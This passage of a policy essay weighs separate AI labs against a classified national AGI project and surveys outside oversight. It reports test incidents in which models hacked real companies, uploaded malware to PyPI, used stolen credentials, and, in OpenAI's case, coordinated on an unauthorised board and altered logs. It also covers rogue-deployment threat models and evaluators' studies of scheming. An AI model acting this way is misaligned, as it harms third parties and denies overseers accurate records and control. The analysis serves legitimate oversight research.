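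The evidence for Meta is weaker. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the company's case six days after Anthropic urged others to search (ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta described the intrusion as similar to those at other companies (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). The timing suggests that the earlier disclosures prompted Meta to search or to go public. But *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that a mistake by Meta's evaluation partner caused the intrusion, and the partner may have raised the alarm.

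Google confirmed its incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* had found out about them, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), which accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google was by then one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a lapse. Google may not have known about the intrusions in May. Irregular, the security firm that ran Google's tests, had also built Anthropic's, and Anthropic wrote that Irregular learned of the fault only in late July. Even if Google learned of its own case then, it took about seven weeks to tell the public.

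### A fault in a shared supplier

Anthropic and Google had both relied on Irregular, and apparently so had Meta. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Irregular's explanation that it had designed tests around a fictional company whose name accidentally matched a real internet domain, and that some test environments had unintended internet access. In one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real system. In two others it found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems.

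This was a common-cause failure. Separate ownership did not prevent it because the developers, despite having different models, staffs and managers, bought tests from the same supplier. A merger would have added little to this overlap. A government that wanted to keep developers separate to preserve independent checks would also need to ask who supplies their tests, computers and monitoring software.

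Separate ownership did help with discovery. OpenAI's disclosure described a fault similar enough to prompt the right search, although the two faults differed. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to get out, while Claude had used a connection that someone had left open.

Such warnings are valuable even when every developer has made the same mistake. Suppose three developers share a hidden fault and each has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing it in any month. A developer on its own would take ten months on average to notice it. If the first to notice tells the others, all three know within four months on average, because the chance that at least one notices in a given month is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). If the first to notice keeps quiet, the other two gain nothing. A merged project with a single security team would also take ten months on average,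 although one search of its records would then cover all its models. It could shorten that time by having several teams look for faults.

### What competitors could not see

No other company caught any of these intrusions, and doing so would have been very difficult. They happened in private tests, some of them on unreleased models, and the records stayed with the developers and their supplier. The models also ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, so a competitor testing the products through the ordinary API would probably have seen nothing alarming.

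Other outsiders were sometimes better placed to notice mistakes. In the most serious Claude case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install packages from. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used login details stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute caught 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in its own tests from 26 July, according to the AI Incident Database. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

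Competitors were no better able to correct a company's account of its own failure. In July, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. It said that it had found them itself, that Claude had not needed a new exploit to reach the internet, that the cause was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and that its newest model had stopped the attack after identifying the target as real.

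By September the last two of these claims looked much weaker. Anthropic had rerun its models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence they were given. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer clues that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that both models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing, that Mythos 5 had been reckless, and that the incidents did involve misalignment. It withdrew its earlier account of what Claude had believed.

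Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but no competitor could have made it, because other companies had only one of the transcripts and no access to the models' internal activity. The episode is also a reason for caution about Google's claim that its own incidents were not misalignment. Gemini did stop after working out that the systems belonged to real companies, which supports the claim. But Anthropic had said much the same about similar incidents before it studied them closely, and nobody outside Google has published a comparable study of the Gemini incidents.

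Disclosure did prove useful to competitors. Anthropic built new tests that imitate its own incidents and those at other companies, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At rates this high, almost any tester with the right scenario and access would have found the problem. Anthropic's staff had the access but had never tried a hacking test that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. A competitor might have thought of one, but it would have needed Anthropic's permission to run it on an unreleased model.

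### Flaws that competitors did find

Competitors have a better record with faults that appear in released products. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word forever, sometimes printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and, following the usual practice in security research, waited 90 days before publishing so that the company could fix the problem first.

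Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, though artificial, also exposed a fault in competitors' models, and the other developers could run the tests themselves.

In both cases the people who found the flaw were researchers who wanted to publish. There is less evidence of companies looking for dangers in a competitor's product to win its customers. They may fear the same scrutiny of their own models, or they may mention a rival's weakness only in private sales pitches.

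Companies also limit what rivals can do with their models. In August 2025, the month the joint results appeared, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, but this leaves the company being tested to decide what counts as a safety test.

### How strong the check is

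In the earlier model, keeping five companies separate was justified only if c, the chance that a competitor catches a failure in time, was above about a third. For two companies, c had to be above a half. The 2026 record suggests that c is currently close to zero for dangers that appear in private testing or internal use. For dangers visible in a released model, c is higher, though nobody has a good estimate.

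The warnings that followed OpenAI's disclosure came after the harm, so they don't raise c, but they lower the chance that the next developer will fail in the same way. This helps a lot while failures are small enough to learn from, but not at all if the first failure is catastrophic. It also depends on companies choosing to publish, and Google's silence shows that they may not.

The check could be much stronger if a competitor could test unreleased models with their safeguards off. Ten runs would have a 97 percent chance of exposing a behaviour that occurs 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so the main difficulty would be thinking of the right test. If the competitor thought of it half the time, and persuaded the developer to stop in 70 percent of the cases it found, c would be about 34 percent. That would be just enough to justify keeping five companies separate, provided they overlooked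 different things, but not enough to justify keeping two separate. Both rates are guesses. Developers could improve the chance of finding the right test by having several competitors design tests independently. A regulator could make developers more likely to stop by requiring them to answer a competitor's warning before releasing the model.

The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned would have provided much less than this because it excluded unreleased models. A warning about a model is most useful before its release, when the developer can still decide not to release it.

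## What outside scrutiny has found, and what a classified program would exclude

Competing developers can't test each other's unreleased models, but a few outsiders without frontier models of their own now can. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let independent evaluators study their internal records and, in some cases, work in their offices. The evaluators have corrected the public record on several points. A government project modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably be classified. It could admit reviewers with security clearances, but they could not freely publish what they found, and most of the people who now check frontier developers would lose access to the evidence.

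### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, made the main argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the leaders of any AGI project to hide its progress for some months because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the newest systems were aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of the first group's warnings to act on. The officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

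Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes is aligned. He worries most about faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing them, and he expects at least a few in a hurried project run largely by AI. If the system turned out to be aligned, the same small group could use it to take power. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking the safety arguments and studying the models.

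How much outside reviewers would help depends on how obscure the flaws are. Suppose each reviewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a particular flaw, and reviewers err independently. Thirty reviewers would all miss it 97 percent of the time (0.999³⁰). With 300 reviewers, the figure falls to 74 percent, and with 3,000, to 5 percent. But if each reviewer had a one in five chance of noticing the flaw, the original 30 would almost certainly find it, and the rest would add almost nothing. Thousands of outsiders would also raise many false alarms, which the project's small staff would have to sort through.

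### What disclosure would give away

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also doubts that secrecy would keep the Chinese government from finding out. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did.

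Critics reply that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so companies would learn things from publication that they would not otherwise learn about their rivals. Even a list of test scores can show which line of research is working and help a competitor raise money to pursue it. A merger would remove much of this objection, because the project would have no American rivals. Foreign developers could still benefit, though, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would probably think that reason enough for secrecy.

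The other objection is that researchers could misuse their access. Safety researchers often want versions of a model that have not learned to refuse dangerous requests. If a researcher asks such a model how to make a virus more infectious, a monitor can't easily tell whether the purpose is research or an attack. Limiting access to vetted researchers and having people read a small sample of their conversations would reduce this risk without removing it.

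Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies keep weights and code secret but make much of the rest public. Once its models passed agreed thresholds, a company would publish the best scores of its internal systems. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. It would also publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its employees could criticise that case without asking permission. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is less sure of these particular measures than of the danger of secrecy.

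### What outside reviewers have found

The clearest example of outsiders correcting the record is METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, but METR found that roughly 700 had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to get past a hacking test, and some models tried to delete or alter the records of what they did. OpenAI's report, released alongside METR's, did not include the number of agents involved, but the company confirmed METR's figure.

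Preparing for a review can also expose mistakes before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic searched its test records in July but missed a set of runs that had internet access. Its staff found the runs in August while gathering records for METR. The runs included the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

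METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 report put the risk from models automating research and development at very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) later published an updated review, in which it anticipated that Anthropic would make changes to the public report.

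For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR's staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. No single company could have published such a comparison, because none can see the others' internal models.

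In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

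That review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or vetoed it. It did neither, and METR says that none of the review's conclusions changed before publication. This is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a hostile review, since this one agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion.

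In November METR published a deeper assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The private data also showed how a public summary can mislead without being false. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its private report that its central estimate was just below two and that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

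So far, the reviews have mostly changed how much confidence Anthropic's conclusions deserve, rather than overturning them. METR accepted in both the October and November reviews that catastrophic risk was low. But its disagreement about the reasons matters, since if the risk is low mainly due to the models' limits, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

Public disclosure also allows people with no special access to check developers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts that Anthropic's August risk report revealed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. In October, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic and a letter, from which the company had since retreated, telling Congress that a misconfiguration explained its hacking incidents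 better than misaligned goals did. Dario Amodei answered Calvin at length and accepted that the company had made some mistakes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin could make these criticisms without a clearance because he knew what Anthropic had written.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, external evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies scheming, argues that this is too late. A misaligned model might do damage while the developer is still using it privately, for example by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo points out that tests of a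 finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic was the first to offer outside evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had begun working under this arrangement. They have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

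The November assessment was an early test of how narrow the redactions would be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

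OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

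In September Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the program falls short of the promise. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work.

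### Doubts about the evaluators

The harshest criticism of embedded evaluation is in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

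The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors the way an AI company can remove its evaluators. The evaluators' lack of authority has mattered more at OpenAI than at Anthropic so far, since OpenAI's evaluator says its access shrank. The social ties are a reason to expect some leniency or shared assumptions, but METR has said that a risk report did not support its own conclusion, which suggests METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes.

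In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that the companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants evaluators to spend less time verifying claims and more time producing evidence that others can inspect. Publishing that evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, which are legally and socially difficult to share privately. It would also open the evidence to scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress, and show which evaluators are competent and which ones a company chose because they were friendly.

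Cotra's last point weighs against relying on a few trusted reviewers. If METR, Apollo and Anthropic's own safety team share a blind spot, another private review by the same people won't reveal it, but someone new who can read the evidence might. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly argues that access must come with expertise and repeatable tests, though Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

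### Stronger models behind closed doors

A classified project would replace an industry that is already fairly secretive. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. If a company kept its strongest models for internal use only, customers, academics and competitors could never test them.

Few outsiders can examine such models. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Even with the other assessors, there are probably only a few dozen outside reviewers, which might double the group Kokotajlo was worried about. That is far below his lowest estimate of what openness would bring.

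But trade secrecy is easier to reverse than classification. A company can publish a finding if its chief executive decides to, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. In a classified project, an official with the legal power to declassify the finding would first have to agree, and that official might think a warning about an American model would mainly help China.

### How classification works

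The main rules for classifying information come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. An authorised official can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could be expected to damage national security. The information must fall into one of the order's categories, which include scientific and technological matters related to national security and would easily cover AGI. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely enforce that rule, because they would have to know what the classified information was.

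To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. Clearances don't have to be rare, since more than four million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. But only US citizens can normally get one, and many of the leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. A university laboratory that relies on foreign students could lose most of the people able to do the work.

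The government can further divide a secret program into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. This limits how much one spy can steal, but it also makes problems harder for a reviewer to notice. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI covers training, testing, internal use and monitoring because a scheming model might leave traces in any of them. In a compartmented project, four reviewers might each see only one of these areas and be forbidden to discuss their findings with each other.

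Most information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Act. It is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law is compatible with free speech.

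No comparable law covers AI. Under the executive order alone, an academic who finds a flaw in a common training method can publish it, even if a secret project uses the same method. If Congress made frontier AI research born secret, the academic could break the law by publishing the flaw, even without ever having seen a classified document.

### Records, courts and whistleblowers

If a developer were nationalised, the public could request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies but not private companies. But people would seldom get answers about AGI, because the act exempts properly classified records. An agency can also refuse to say whether records exist if that fact is itself secret.

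People harmed by a project could sue, but the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, which sometimes ends the case. The leading precedent, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the 1948 crash of a B-29 bomber in Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash asked for the accident report, and the Air Force said that releasing it would reveal secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the equipment but showed that the Air Force had not modified the aircraft to prevent engine fires, as its own orders required.

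Employees could still report problems to an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, and in some cases to the intelligence committees of Congress. But the Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't protect anyone who gives classified information to the public. It also excludes the main intelligence agencies, so staff would have more protection if the Department of Energy ran the project than if the National Security Agency did. The Espionage Act carries a sentence of up to ten years for each offence, and courts have not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public.

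A dissenter could also lose their clearance, and with it their job. Federal law forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, judges have been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. Kokotajlo also expects the project's leaders to bring the president in early, so that the president's first thought will be "Traitor!" when someone later objects.

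The table applies these rules to the outside checks that exist today. It assumes a classified American project that releases few or no models.

| Outside check | Effect of classification | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Shrinks: only cleared staff, with officials deciding what they publish | Funding for clearances and a right to issue unclassified summaries |
| Academics testing the project's models | Ends, apart from a few cleared advisers | Monitored access of the kind Kokotajlo proposes |
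| Academics working on their own models | Survives | A born-secret law for AI would end much of it |
| Foreign institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Ends by default | An agreement to share secrets with allies |
| Journalists and campaigners | Shrinks to leaks, budgets and visible accidents | Regular unclassified reports |
| Employees warning the public | Ends | Internal channels survive, but the public hears nothing |
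| Lawsuits | Shrinks | A judge willing to read the evidence in private |
| Federal Trade Commission | Ends for a government agency, and shrinks for its contractors | A new law giving it or another regulator authority |

Cleared evaluators might find as much as today's evaluators do, or more. With a clearance, METR could still have counted the 700 agents, and a government project could have shown it every record. But other developers and academics might never have learned the number or been able to judge METR's methods. Some accidents would still come to light because they harm outsiders, who are free to complain. Outsiders can only complain if they notice the harm, though, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached about its own intrusions had not noticed them.

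### Disclosure laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models when they release them. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects staff responsible for managing such risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company.

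These rules would not reach a project that the federal government ran itself, because under the Constitution a state can't regulate federal operations without Congress's permission. It is less clear whether they would reach a private contractor. States can apply many general laws to federal contractors, but not in ways that control or obstruct the government's work, and a court might decide that requiring reports on a secret weapons program does so. Even if the law applied, a contractor could redact whatever it must to protect national security or comply with federal law, so it might publish a document that was mostly redacted. It would have to explain the redactions as far as secrecy allowed, so Californians would at least know that information had been withheld.

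The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a model that never leaves an American government data centre is not on the European market. Much of what companies send to the AI Office is also confidential.

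European rules could regain some force if a merged project supplied its models to private companies, as in Davidson and Hadshar's more limited version of consolidation. Companies selling those models in Europe would need information about how the project had trained and tested them. If the US government refused to release that information, the EU could keep the products out of its market but could not compel the project to disclose it. An exemption for secret uses only would also be hard to apply to a base model that both soldiers and ordinary customers use.

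### A project with few staff left to object

Classification mostly affects what people can say about a project, but automation could also reduce the number of people in a position to speak. In 2018, protests by Google's staff helped end the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people than those did, because AI would do much of the research.

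If each member of staff independently has a 1 percent chance of noticing serious misconduct and reporting it to someone outside the project, the chance that at least one of 300 staff does so is 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). With 30 staff, it is 26 percent. The real decline could be steeper, because leaders choosing 30 people to keep would probably prefer people they trusted not to object. Compartmentalization would lower the chance further by hiding the evidence from most of those who remained.

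The AI systems doing the work could in principle raise the alarm themselves, but whether they did would depend on how the project had trained them. Kokotajlo's list of decisions that the small group would make in private includes whether a model should defy its instructions and alert the public if it concluded that the group had become corrupt. Leaders with something to hide would have reason to say no, and honest leaders might too, because a model that acts on its own suspicions is harder to control and could be wrong. A model that excuses its own shortcuts, as models did in the British cheating tests, might also fail to recognise misconduct.

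A project could instead keep more people than the research needs. It could set a minimum number of human safety staff, let some of them see work in more than one compartment, and let them directly contact cleared overseers whom the project's leaders can't dismiss. The extra staff would slow the work and raise the risk of leaks, so the requirement to keep them would have to be in place before automation made them look unnecessary.

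## Oversight bodies inside government technology programs

A classified project could still have overseers. Since the 1940s the US government has given officials and advisers security clearances so that they could look for flaws in its nuclear, space and weapons programs. They have often seen secret designs and unfinished work that no competitor could see. But most of them depend on the same government that runs the program for their seats, staff or access, and events since 2025 show how quickly it can take these away.

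### Promoting and regulating in one agency

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947. From 1954 it had the conflicting jobs of promoting civilian nuclear power and deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to build. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of mostly part-time scientists and engineers, advised it on those safety decisions.

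In 1956 the committee reviewed an experimental reactor that a group of companies wanted to build on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. It advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was eager for private companies to build reactors. The AEC at first withheld the committee's letter from the public, and in August it still granted a construction permit. It reasoned that the companies could settle the open questions before applying for a licence to operate, and the Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1961.

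Congress reacted in 1957 by writing the committee into law. The AEC now had to send the committee every application for a power reactor. It could still ignore the committee's advice, but not without the public being able to see it, because the AEC also had to publish the committee's reports.

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could refuse or suspend a licence. The weapons plants went to the agency that later became the Department of Energy, which both ran them and regulated their safety. A national AGI project would be secret, urgent and owned by the government, so it would resemble the weapons plants more than a civilian power station. The closer precedent is therefore the body that Congress eventually created to oversee those plants.

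### A safety board that can ask but not order

Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 and made it very independent on paper. Under its statute, as amended (reprinted in Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023), the president appoints five nuclear safety experts and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party, and none may work for the Department of Energy or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors. The board can subpoena witnesses, station inspectors at the plants and require the energy secretary to send it classified reports. But the secretary can reject its recommendations, and under the statute nothing the board does may delay the construction of a new plant.

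The board therefore relies on "the power of persuasion", in the words of a source quoted by The Spokesman-Review. This has sometimes been enough. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer on a plant for treating radioactive waste at Hanford in Washington state, warned that the plant's mixing tanks might be unsafe. He lost his place on the project and then wrote to the board. The board's technical staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings, and its intervention led to changes in the plant's design, according to ArcaMax. A competitor could not have done this because it would not have had access to the plans.

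The board is less likely to persuade a secretary who has already decided. In 2019 it made a recommendation about the plants that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons, at Savannah River in South Carolina, and the department rejected it. The board then used its power to demand an annual report on safety improvements there. The 2026 report was due on 4 April and did not arrive.

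By then the board could do little. It has lacked its three-member quorum since its chair retired in January 2025 (American Nuclear Society, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). For the first year without a quorum, the law lets the chair issue recommendations if one other member agrees. But *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that another term ended in October 2025, which left Patricia Lee as the only member, with no one to give that agreement. The president did not have to fire anyone for this to happen, because if he makes no nomination, the statute only requires him to explain the delay to a Senate committee.

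The board's access collapsed soon afterwards. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had no refusals to report to Congress. A year later the board (2026) listed eight, along with many requests that the department had not answered, and called its difficulties the most significant in its history. It could not finish a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas, work in which a stray current could be very dangerous. The dispute was still going on in late November (Neugeboren, 2026).

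In a memo of 10 March 2026, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached to a letter of complaint, two senior department officials told field managers to withhold draft safety standards and internal deliberations from the board and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. They argued that the department has its own duty to protect safety, that the board only advises, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's work. They are right that the board only advises, but the case for their restrictions looks much weaker. The sentence after the exclusion gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work, and Congress amended the law in December 2019 specifically to cover deliberative information.

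The board can still complain publicly. It continues to report to Congress every six months, and outsiders know from those reports what the board has not seen.

Internal problems can also weaken an oversight body. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) that poor relationships among the board's members had earlier made it less effective. The board has since fixed most of those problems.

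### Engineers who said no at NASA

After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and publish an annual report. The panel cannot stop a launch. In 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, critics said the panel had too little influence, and all nine members resigned.

Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle managers responsible for cost and schedule also decided when to waive technical requirements. The board that investigated the accident urged NASA to give control of the requirements and all waivers to an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up in 2005 and reorganised it a year later.

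In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery. They feared that foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle, as had happened to Columbia. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, though one safe flight is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

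The process partly worked, since the two objectors kept their jobs and the public knew about the disagreement before the launch. But the person who made the final decision was also responsible for getting the shuttle flying again. The most reassuring feature was that the crew had a safe place to go if the objectors turned out to be right. An AGI project could copy the procedure and still lack a fallback like that.

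### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The president appoints the director, with Senate approval. A major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on its tests, but the Pentagon may go ahead even after a bad report. The director must also report publicly, and the law quoted by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) requires an unclassified version of any classified report to Congress.

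None of this stopped the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, from shrinking the office in May 2025. He ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His reason was that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons (Breaking Defense, 2025). That August the office dropped nearly 100 of the 251 programs on its oversight list (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

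GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, as Hegseth intended, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Staff also warned that the armed services could use fast-track procurement to avoid the tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one such track. Congress had protected the office's duties, but it had not protected its staffing level or closed the fast-track route.

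### Borrowed academics and internal auditors

JASON is a group of several dozen academics, most with security clearances, that has studied technical questions for the government since 1960. Its members keep their university jobs and choose new members themselves. In 1995 they concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions, which helped President Clinton decide to support a complete test ban. They study only questions an agency pays them to answer, and the agency usually controls the release of classified findings.

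JASON has survived partly because more than one agency has been willing to pay for it. In 2002 the Pentagon agency that funded it stopped doing so after JASON refused to admit three people the agency had chosen, and another Pentagon office took over. When the Pentagon let the contract lapse in 2019, the nuclear weapons agency stepped in. Advisers of this kind would have no other funder if there were a single AGI project with a single budget.

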